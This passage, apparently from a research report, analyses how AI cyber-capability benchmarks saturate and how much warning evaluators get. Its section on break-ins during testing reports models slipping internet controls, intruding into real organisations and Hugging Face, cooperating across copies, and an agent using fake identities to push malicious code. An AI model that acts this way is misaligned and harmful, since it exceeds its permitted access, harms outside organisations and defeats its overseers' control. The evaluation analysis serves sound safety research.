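If models fail because of random slips, success should fall steadily as tasks get longer. Toby Ord modelled this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) by assuming that each minute of human work carries the same risk of failure. The 80% time horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR had measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so success fell sooner on short tasks than this model predicts. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably falls as a task continues.

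*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that such curves can't support that conclusion, because tasks of the same length may differ in their risk of failure. Suppose a model's success rate halves with every 10 minutes of task length on half of the tasks, and with every 1,000 minutes on the rest. Its average success rate is 75% on 10-minute tasks, 47% on 100-minute tasks and 44% on 200-minute tasks. The curve flattens as if the risk were falling, although the risk is constant within every task.

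Repeated runs of the same task give better evidence. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked how often all of a model's runs on one of METR's tasks had the same result. They agreed in 83% of the sets of runs, compared with about 60% expected if success depended only on the model and the task's length, with independent luck in each run. Much of the variation therefore comes from differences between tasks of the same length, some of which a model solves almost every time and others almost never. A missing skill would explain this better than random slips would.

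Zhao used the repeated runs to estimate how the risk of failure changes within a task, and found that it did not clearly decline for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, it seemed to rise. In the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. Zhao concludes that separating the effect of compounding mistakes from differences between tasks would require testing the same task at several lengths.

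A formula that treats a task as a long chain of steps, with a constant risk of failure along the way, can also fit tasks that aren't long chains, so a good fit doesn't establish the cause. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, studied 3,840 attempts at 50 problems that combine mathematics and programming. Success fell with human time roughly as the formula predicts. But they point out that these problems usually depend on one key insight, with little work left once the solver has found it.

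### Human difficulty and model difficulty

AISI's tiers span many years of human experience, but they could still be close together for a model, because human times are, as AISI cautions, only an inexact guide to AI performance. The effect on a ladder depends on the correlation, *r*, between how hard people and models find the tasks. With both measured in standard deviations from the average:

model difficulty = *r* × human difficulty + scatter

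The scatter has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). If *r* is 1, people and models rank the tasks identically. As *r* falls, the tiers' average difficulties for models move closer together, and the tasks within each tier spread out.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated each task's difficulty from models' successes and failures and compared it with the time people needed. The estimates closely matched the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) of 0.81, but *R*² was only 0.45 on the hacking tasks in Cybench. The study left out the Cybench tasks that no model solved, which narrowed the range of difficulty and may have lowered that figure.

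Those figures imply correlations of about 0.9 and 0.67. If two tasks are one standard deviation apart in human difficulty and the scatter follows a bell curve, models would find the task that is harder for humans easier about 7% of the time on METR's tasks and 26% on Cybench's. A ladder built from tasks like Cybench's would therefore put many tasks on the wrong tier for models.

Human completion time can predict difficulty for models well overall but poorly over part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for models was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. The step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for a model than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. One model generation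 would probably saturate tiers placed at 5 and 25 minutes together.

Models' effort may also grow proportionally more slowly than people's as tasks get harder. In the Project Euler study, the number of tokens GPT-5.4 used per correct answer rose with human time to the power of 0.64. A problem that took people ten times as long therefore needed about 4.4 times as many tokens. Holmes and Schmitt included only problems that the model solved at least half the time, so the relationship may not hold for those it usually fails.

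Hacking competitions show the mismatch on individual tasks. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that 44% of human teams solved one logic challenge, compared with about 92% of AI agents. On a cryptography challenge, the figures were 51% and 75%. In reverse engineering, agents did about 10 percentage points worse than people. Agents struggled most with challenges that required many complicated tools or a long series of dependent actions.

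Human ratings still have some value. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) sorted CTFs into four difficulty bands, and success fell sharply from one band to the next. Claude 4 Sonnet solved all the "very easy" tasks and just over 40% of the "difficult" ones. Weaker models, such as GPT-4.1, solved fewer than half the "medium" tasks and under 10% of the "difficult" ones. The bands put the tasks in roughly the right order for these models, even if they ranked some individual tasks wrongly.

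Models may also master one type of task before another, regardless of tier. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that AI agents learned to solve cryptography challenges reliably before other types. The agents could solve challenges based on well-known attacks on badly implemented encryption, but people were still needed for those that required new mathematics. A model that learns the well-known attacks will improve on every tier that includes them.

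### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different changes in the scores, and each implies different conditions under which tiers would fall one at a time.

| Explanation | What should change when a new model arrives | When tiers fall one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers are close together for models | Log-odds rise by about the same amount on every tier | The gaps between tiers are larger than the rise in ability |
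| Steps become more reliable | Log-odds rise more on tiers with longer tasks | Task lengths differ by a larger factor than the fall in the error rate |
| The model gains one missing skill | Scores rise on every tier that needs the skill | Higher tiers also need another skill that the model lacks |
| People and models rank tasks differently | Some types of task improve on every tier, while others on the same tiers do not | People and models find the same tasks hard, and the tiers are far enough apart |

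The rise from o1 to o3 looks most like a common shift, but more reliable steps could also have caused it. If the *p*^*n* model were exactly right, the error rate per step would have fallen by the same factor on every tier. The scores imply factors of about 6.7, 5.3 and 3.9. With so few tasks, chance could explain that spread. OpenAI ranked its tasks by the knowledge they required, so the professional tasks may not have needed many more steps than the collegiate ones.

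The result is clearer on FrontierMath. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5, several releases later, log-odds rose by about 1.2 on Tiers 1–3 and 3.0 on Tier 4, which brought the two scores level. An equal rise in log-odds would have preserved the gap between them, and under *p*^*n* longer tasks would have stayed harder at any level of reliability. The newer model must have gained something that mattered more for Tier 4, unless faulty problems remaining in Tiers 1–3 held that score down.

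In most cases, scores for whole tiers can't show why the tiers fell together, because different sets of solved tasks can produce the same average. Evaluators would need to publish results for each task over repeated runs, with the type of skill it requires and the reason for each failure. They could also keep the model fixed and remove one obstacle at a time, as OpenAI did when it supplied part of the solution code. If scores then rose on every tier, that obstacle was a shared cause of failure.

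Scores on different tiers can also rise together slowly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses workers' ratings of AI on job tasks, contrasts sudden gains on tasks of a particular length with gradual gains on tasks of all lengths. Its results were closer to the gradual pattern, with success falling only slightly as tasks got longer. On 1.5-hour tasks, the best models' success rate rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Scores on closely spaced tiers jump together only if the new model is much more capable than the last one tested.

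The hardest tier can still appear to move on its own. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows scores on its hard challenges rising between mid-2025 and late autumn. Each point on its curve averages the best models available at the time, with different scaffolds, so the curve doesn't show how much any single release added. Ability may also have been rising before the scores did. A shift of 2.4 units, like the one from o1 to o3, would raise a tier's success rate from 0.5% to only about 5%. At that rate, eight tasks with five attempts each would produce about two successes on average, and could easily produce none.

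## How much of a jump comes from the measurement

Scores can jump because a model has become more capable, but also because of how evaluators count successes, which tasks they use and how often they test. These choices probably exaggerated several of the jumps described above. They don't explain every jump, since scores also rose sharply on private tasks, under fixed token budgets and on tests that give partial credit.

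### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2022, researchers reported that language models had "emergent abilities", which were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made the best-known objection, arguing that the suddenness came mainly from how the models were scored.

Suppose a model has to write a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*. If only a perfect answer earns credit, its expected score is *p*^5. If the test counts wrong digits instead, the expected count is 5(1 − *p*).

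| Chance of getting each digit right | Wrong digits, on average | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong digits falls by one at each step, while the share of perfect answers rises by 14 points and then by 42.

Schaeffer and his co-authors found this pattern in the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they rescored the same answers by the number of errors, the sharp rises became gradual. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, two scoring rules that give no partial credit accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

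Capture-the-flag tasks are scored the same way. A run that ends one command short of the flag gets the same zero as a run that makes no progress. o4-mini had a near miss like this in the simpler of OpenAI's first two cyber range scenarios. Without help, it reached every milestone OpenAI tracked but failed the scenario because it didn't carry out the final exploit.

Partial credit can also mislead, because it can rate failed runs above successful ones. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divided reverse engineering into eight stages and recorded which ones each run reached. On the harder of two public task collections, successful runs reached 71% of the stages and failed runs 47%. On the easier collection, successful runs reached 65% and failed runs 69%, probably because agents often found a shortcut to the flag.

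### How the 2023 argument has held up

Later studies support the warning about scoring but not the idea that it explains every jump. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, question the replacement measure. For example, a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that a logarithmic axis can make a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look smooth.

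Some jumps remain even when scoring is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models assigned to the correct answers on two knowledge tests. That probability stayed flat until the models' error at predicting text fell below a certain level, and then rose, as accuracy did.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Its experiments repeated the same training many times from different random starting points. Near the model size at which a skill appears, some runs learned it and others failed, with few in between, even when the skill was measured with a continuous score. According to Berti and colleagues, a run's chance of success rose smoothly with model size. A developer that trains one large model could therefore see a sudden jump even though the odds had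 been improving gradually.

Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in two leaderboard snapshots, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. But a curve fitted to thousands of models can smooth over a jump by a single leading model, which is the kind of jump that matters for early warning.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute how suddenly new abilities emerge. They mostly compare models of different sizes trained in similar ways. Successive releases such as o1 and o3 also differ in training methods and tool use, so neither side's results settle how sudden the change between those releases was.

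### Twelve attempts at each task

OpenAI's use of pass@12 widens the differences between weak models. If one model succeeds in 5% of single attempts and another in 20%, their chances of at least one success in 12 attempts are 46% and 93%, so a 15-point difference becomes a 47-point difference.

Scoring a model on repeated attempts can also make tiers seem to saturate together. If a model's single-attempt success rates on three tiers were 20%, 30% and 50%, and the tasks within each tier were equally hard, its pass@12 scores would be 93%, 99% and almost 100%. All three tiers would look saturated, though the model would fail most single attempts on the first two.

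Real tiers contain tasks of varying difficulty, which weakens the effect. By OpenAI's corrected figures, deep research succeeded in about 18% of its attempts on the professional tier. If every task had been equally hard, it would have scored about 90% at pass@12 instead of 47%. The model must have solved some tasks fairly reliably and others almost never. The rise from o1 to o3 is therefore probably smaller per attempt than at pass@12, but not by as much as the equal-difficulty formula implies.

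The steep rise on AISI's expert tier doesn't have this problem, because AISI reports average success per attempt.

Pass@12 is useful for early warning because it reveals a skill while the model is still unreliable. A success rate of 5% per attempt is easy to overlook, but it can produce a much more noticeable pass@12 score of 46%.

### Public tasks and remembered answers

The training data for OpenAI's models may have included solutions to the CTF challenges OpenAI tests them on. Epoch AI describes these challenges as a filtered part of NYU CTF Bench, a public collection of competition challenges from 2017 to 2023, so studies of that collection are directly relevant to OpenAI's difficulty tiers.

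In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) compared it with five live competitions, whose challenges were new. They tested three models in two scaffolds, with up to three attempts at each challenge. The average success rate was 14.4% on the old challenges and 6.3% on the new ones. Ratings of the competitions suggested broadly similar difficulty, but the study could not separate the effect of leaked solutions from that of harder tasks.

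The three models ranked in the same order on both sets. This matters because leaked answers that help an old and a new model equally raise both scores without creating a jump between them. But all three models were weak at these tasks, so we can infer little from their ranking about a much stronger successor.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) also points out that average scores can't show which successes came from solving the challenge. Benkraouda and colleagues tested for memorised answers by asking models for the flag from a challenge's description, without its files. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of challenges from picoCTF, the easier collection. No model did so for any NYU challenge.

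They then renamed challenges that a model had already solved, or reworded the descriptions, and ran the model again. On the NYU challenges, Opus 4.7 lost about 8 percentage points and GPT-5 lost 25 to 30. Some of this loss is probably chance, because each model had solved the originals in a single attempt and might have failed a second attempt even without the changes. But the program files stayed the same, so a model could still have recognised them.

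Other evidence suggests that leaked solutions matter less. *AICrypto* (2025) compared 85 cryptography challenges whose official solutions were online with 65 that had none. Models did no better on the challenges with online solutions and tended to do worse, although the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

*GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports how GPT-5 performed in live capture-the-flag competitions. The model finished 25th of 368 active teams in one of the year's hardest. The challenges were newly written, so memorised solutions can't explain that result. For some challenges, the researchers helped a little by pasting the text into ChatGPT and passing back error messages. They did not enter an older model for comparison, so the result shows that GPT-5 was skilled but not how much it had improved.

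Leaked solutions probably raised the scores on OpenAI's ladder. But for leaks to explain the rise from o1 to o3, o3 would have to have memorized far more of the same solutions than o1 did. AISI's tasks are private, so leaks are a less likely explanation for its results. Models occasionally break a test's rules to succeed, but OpenAI reports that METR detected this in only about 1% of o3's attempts and counted those attempts as failures even when they succeeded.

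### Small tiers and larger budgets

A small tier can hide early progress. With five attempts at each of AISI's six longest tasks, a model that succeeds 2% of the time would fail all 30 attempts more often than not. If the next model succeeded half the time, the skill would seem to have appeared in a single generation.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes a remedy called PassUntil. The tester runs the model until it has succeeded a set number of times, then estimates its success rate by dividing that number by the number of attempts. At a 2% success rate, the first success takes 50 attempts on average. This is practical for short answers, but AISI allows 50 million tokens per attempt on its upper tiers, so the first success on one hard task could take 2.5 billion tokens.

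Luck can also exaggerate a rise in scores, but it is unlikely to exaggerate rises on several tiers at once. If OpenAI's professional tier had about 33 tasks, the 46-point gain from o1 to o3 was more than four times its standard error. Scores on the other two tiers rose by similar amounts.

AISI checked whether its time-horizon trend depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimated doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, compared with 4.7 months for the full set. This check does not rule out the possibility that the six longest tasks are unusually easy for AI. AISI also has few human timings for those six.

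Changes in token budgets are a more serious problem. AISI found that models solved around 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more. An evaluator who raises the cap between two models may credit the newer one with solving tasks that the older one could also have solved with the higher cap.

The number of runs can also differ between models, and this partly determines which model is the first to finish a task. On "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, AISI gave several older models five runs with 100 million tokens and gave Mythos Preview ten. A model that finishes the attack in 10% of its runs has a 41% chance of finishing at least once in five runs and a 65% chance in ten.

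Larger token budgets can't explain the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's perfect record on AISI's longest tasks, because AISI kept the token cap fixed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, found that models trained with more computation scored higher at any token budget, and that extra tokens eventually stopped helping.

Benkraouda and colleagues similarly found that a larger budget did little for models that had reached their spending limit. When they raised the limit from $3 to $5 per challenge, Opus 4.7 solved 14% of the challenges it had failed and GPT-5 solved 10%. AISI studied much larger increases, of tenfold or more, so a bigger budget might have let the models solve more challenges.

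### Gaps between tested models

Several small steps look like one large one if nobody tests the models in between. Schaeffer and his co-authors listed this as another source of apparent jumps. When they studied GPT-3, OpenAI offered four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Steady improvement between those two sizes would look like a sudden jump.

The same can happen between releases. o1 scored 13% on OpenAI's professional tier and o3 scored 59%. If OpenAI had tested three versions in between, spaced evenly in log-odds, they would have scored about 21%, 32% and 45%, and no step would have reached the 20 points that count as a jump. OpenAI actually tested two models in between, and the step from o3-mini to deep research was still 26 points.

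More frequent testing would have made the rise look smoother and could have given people time to react. An evaluator who sees a score of 13% and then 59% gets no warning in between, even if an untested version inside the company would have scored 32%.

### Rises under other tests and scoring rules

The strongest evidence that some of the jumps reflect real gains comes from tests with different weaknesses. Mythos Preview's lead on Epoch AI's index rests partly on ExploitBench, an unsaturated test that gives partial credit. For each of 41 flaws, ExploitBench counts how many of 16 capabilities a model gains, such as reading any part of the program's memory. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't fully explain the lead.

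The tests in the index also came from several organisations, but these organisations weren't entirely independent, since Irregular worked with both AISI and OpenAI. Outside tests don't always confirm a developer's result, as Irregular's first results for Codex-Max showed.

All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes the right choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a pass-or-fail test as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold, and recommends replacing such tests with continuous scores before anyone claims that an ability has emerged. In a real attack, however, the threshold depends on the target. An exploit that almost works gives the attacker no control of the machine, so a small gain in skill can turn a harmless failure into a break-in. Other harms are more gradual, because an intruder who gets halfway through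 a network may already have stolen passwords.

### Smooth progress can still come without notice

The debate often merges the claim that the underlying ability grew smoothly with the claim that an evaluator watching the scores would have had advance notice. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported the 2023 finding as a reason to stop worrying about unpredictable jumps. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

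*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, uses multiple-choice tests to show how the first claim can hold while the second fails. The researchers first measured the log-probability that each model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. For about 90% of the questions in a science set, this had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation. When they compared the correct answer only with the wrong answers on offer, the share of questions with a correlation that high fell to about 40%.

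Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because a model's choice also depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong answer, which fluctuates as models grow. The Brier score, a continuous measure that had made some jumps disappear in 2023, did not restore the lost predictability. Hacking tasks have no list of wrong answers, so this exact mechanism doesn't apply to them. But a hacking score is even further removed from the probability of a piece of text, because it depends on a long series of commands and on how the target responds.

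A smooth measure gives warning only if evaluators track it and know what level of it corresponds to danger. AISI had a smooth measure on "The Last Ones" because it counted steps as well as finished attacks. No model finished the attack before Mythos Preview, which did so in 3 of 10 runs. Evaluators could tell from the step count that earlier models were getting halfway, but not that the next one would sometimes finish.

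## What models still failed when the top tier filled

A high score on a ladder's top tier doesn't mean that a model poses the danger the tier is meant to detect. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex matched OpenAI's record on the professional CTFs, and OpenAI treated it as High for cybersecurity. But when Irregular tested the model on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's own benchmark of whole attacks, the model completed none of the scenarios.

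Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains how the company builds these scenarios. Irregular's staff study real incidents, map the choices the attackers faced, and create new networks that present similar choices. A model may have to extract information from a recorded meeting or deal with simulated employees, some more cautious than others. Some monitoring tools react to the model's actions. Irregular keeps the scenarios private.

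According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, the model often found a plausible way in, but then lost track of what it was doing over several stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular argues that most hacking tests are too short to reveal these problems, because early mistakes don't have time to build up.

The agent software may partly explain the score of zero. Irregular ran the model in OpenAI's Codex, which had also done poorly in METR's tests of unattended work. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex, which also scored zero, noted that other agent software might do better. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero too, so the difficulty was not limited to OpenAI's models.

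### Two months from zero to 29%

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners about two months after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its CyScenarioBench runs. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the scores it had collected by June were comparable across developers.

| Model | Average success | Scenarios solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0% | 0 |
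| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 7 of 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9 of 10 |

The first two rows show that February's reassuring result was out of date by April. Because they compare models from different companies, they don't show how much either company's models improved in one step.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* still called the model unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish. If every scenario had the same number of attempts, Sol succeeded about 44% of the time on the seven scenarios it solved at least once, and Astra succeeded about 66% of the time on its nine. Astra therefore solved a larger share of the scenarios and was more consistent on those it solved. The change from 11 scenarios to 10 probably matters little, because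 Sol scored 27% when Irregular tested it alongside Astra.

### What the tasks leave out

Unlike CTF players, who know that someone planted a weakness, real attackers don't know whether there is a way in, and they can waste days on systems that yield nothing. *From Controlled to the Wild*, a paper on AI agents that test security, argues that tests with fixed goals don't measure the open-ended exploration and strategic decisions that real targets require. In an earlier assessment, Irregular also found that models struggled in noisy environments.

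Cyber ranges make the attack longer, but AISI's early ones gave the model network access from the start, with no defenders and no penalty for alerts. The results could change a great deal if alerts had consequences. Suppose a model always finishes a 32-step attack when there are no defenders. If each step carried a 5% chance that a defender would notice and shut it out, it would finish only 19% of the time (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). Retries would also help much less against a defender already on alert.

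Models have improved least at avoiding detection. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 53% of attempts at Irregular's challenges on this skill, and GPT-6 Astra, seven months later, in 52%. Over the same period, scores rose from 86% to 100% on network attacks and from 72% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular may have changed the challenges between rounds, but Sol and Astra also scored within one percentage point of each other on avoiding detection when it tested them together. Astra never solved two of the 22 challenges, and both must have been about avoiding detection, since it succeeded in every attempt at the other two types.

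### Ranges that fight back

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested active defence by adding AI agents that defend the network. Attacking agents succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended ranges and 0–55% with defenders present. The effect depended heavily on how well the defenders could monitor the network. The best attacker tested was Claude Opus 4.6, so the results predate the stronger models released from April onwards.

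Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, tested models without supporting software on a defended company network and scored them on actions confirmed in the network's logs. Only Claude Mythos got from first access to full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) warns that testing models in isolation understates the risk. The company revised its rankings after testing newer models.

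AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no planted route through the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, as it does when measuring capability.

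Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The paper also notes that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Unless Sol lacked the same head start, the error can't explain why Astra always succeeded and Sol always failed. Zero Energy therefore removes much of the doubt about better-secured networks, but not about networks where people respond to an attack.

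### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Mythos Preview's lead on Epoch AI's index came mostly from its skill at turning weaknesses into working attacks, rather than at finding them. Anthropic found that the model could often turn a flaw into full control of a program, even with little information about the flaw. Earlier models rarely managed this.

In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it had to rely on indirect evidence of how well models find them. It counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But spending on the search had also risen, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

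The security start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so this doesn't show that the small models could have discovered the flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, but said the model had found no new kinds of flaw.

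The strongest grounds for scepticism come from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its code is among the most thoroughly checked in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that turned out to be false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools.

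Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI models were already very good at finding flaws. But curl may also have had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have had little to report. Epoch suspects that Mythos Preview's real advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That would still matter, because people have to check each report before fixing anything.

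High scores on known flaws can also overstate how well a model exploits new ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the partial-credit test where Mythos Preview had gained much of its lead, but only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The new flaws may have been harder, but Astra could also have learned about some of the old ones in training.

### Real systems with nothing planted

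Irregular designed *FrontierCyber* to test whether models can attack current phones, databases and other software with their usual defences in place. Each challenge has a fixed starting point and goal, such as reading protected data, with no hint of where a weakness might be. Some challenges require the model to discover a new flaw, while others involve a known flaw in a realistic configuration. Since nobody knows the solution beforehand, Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as how closely experts have already examined the software.

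| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Scores on Easy and Hard both started low and rose by more than 20 points, so this was a multi-tier jump, although no tier came close to saturation. Contrary to the predicted order, both models did better on Hard than on Medium, so a warning based on models finishing the Medium challenges first would have come too late.

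These scores are comparable only within one snapshot, a dated version of the challenges and the systems they use. Software makers fix old flaws and researchers publish new ones, so the same challenge can become harder or easier. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%, in an earlier assessment, but 15% when Irregular tested it alongside Astra. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's earlier one would therefore overstate the improvement between the two models.

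Both models found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. GPT-5.5 had already found the most serious ones that Sol found. Astra found and exploited several that Sol had missed, but it failed against fully hardened targets.

In August, a month before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the higher of its two danger levels. No model had solved the top tier by then. An empty top tier therefore did not prove that a model was safe, just as a nearly full one in February had not proved that a model was dangerous.

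### Break-ins during testing

In summer 2026, developers and evaluators disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises run in Irregular's test environment. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models used basic techniques to get into three organisations' systems. The two organisations that Anthropic could contact had not noticed the intrusions.

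Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, before GPT-5.3-Codex scored zero on CyScenarioBench. The two models came from different companies, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a model evidently didn't need to master long, difficult scenarios to harm a poorly protected organisation.

Anthropic at first mainly blamed the faulty set-up, because the models had said they believed everything was simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. That finding is about the models' behaviour. The evidence of their skill is that a single copy could keep working towards a goal for between 10 and 34 hours and get into systems with ordinary weaknesses.

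OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case in Irregular's environment, where one of its models used a basic weakness to get into a real website. The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, required much more skill. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then used previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's live systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, although GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

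The models broke into a real company while looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of those tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with each other during the incident. Some of the 198 may have no solution. The models managed the break-in while stuck on test questions, so a model's failures on a benchmark don't put an upper limit on what it can do elsewhere.

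Hugging Face's systems were in active use, and OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. The incident is therefore some evidence about attacks on defended targets. It doesn't show what one model can do alone, because many copies had found ways to share discoveries and divide the work, and some used enormous amounts of computation. CyScenarioBench doesn't yet fully cover attacks by several cooperating agents, so its scores could understate what such a group can do.

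AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no model had to escape to get online. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

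These incidents don't give a success rate against real targets. Anthropic found its first three in a review of about 141,000 runs, but in most of those runs the model never tried to attack an outside system. The incidents also don't show whether the models could have evaded a defender who was looking for them, because nobody had asked the models to hide and two of the victims weren't watching closely enough to notice.

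## How much lead time the ladders gave

A ladder's lead time helps only if some of it is left after people have tested the model, reported the result and decided what to do. What is left is the usable notice. For a ladder that measures time horizons, a rough estimate is:

usable notice = (doublings between alarm and danger level × doubling time) − jump ahead of trend − interval between tests − time to report and decide

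The number of doublings is log₂(danger length ÷ alarm length), and the doubling time is how long the best models take to double their time horizon. Multiplying the two gives the lead time under steady progress. The other terms are the months lost when a model arrives early, when testing happens some time after models reach the alarm level, and while people write reports and make decisions.

Suppose evaluators set the alarm at one-hour tasks and the danger level at eight-hour tasks, three doublings apart. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, three doublings take 14.1 months. Epoch AI's central estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's lead is 7 months, and a jump of that size would remove about half of the lead time. If tests are three months apart and reporting and deciding take another month, about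 3 months remain.

At a faster pace, no lead time is left. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts METR's latest doubling time at about 3.6 months, for tasks that are largely software work. At that rate, three doublings take 10.8 months, which is less than the 11 months of deductions.

Suppose the last model tested had a horizon just under an hour, so there was no alarm. Evaluators test the next model three months later, and it is seven months ahead of trend, so ten months of progress arrive in one step. With a 4.7-month doubling time, the horizon rises to about 4.4 hours, and models need another four months to reach eight hours. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the horizon rises to 6.9 hours, and models reach eight hours in less than a month, before officials have finished deciding.

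The size of the jump matters most and is the least certain number. Epoch AI's interval for it is 3 to 13 months. At the 4.7-month pace, a 3-month jump would leave 7 months of usable notice, and with a 13-month jump, models would reach the danger level about 3 months before anyone was ready to act. The example also assumes that later models keep the lead, and if they fall back to the old trend, the 7 months return.

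Evaluators would lose the full 3 months between tests only if models reached the alarm level just after a test. On average they would lose half that. They could also set the alarm lower, but to keep six months of usable notice at the 3.6-month pace, they would need to set it at about 18 minutes. That is close to the 16 minutes at which AISI placed Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the alarm would go off for many models that pose little danger.

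### Estimates of the doubling time kept falling

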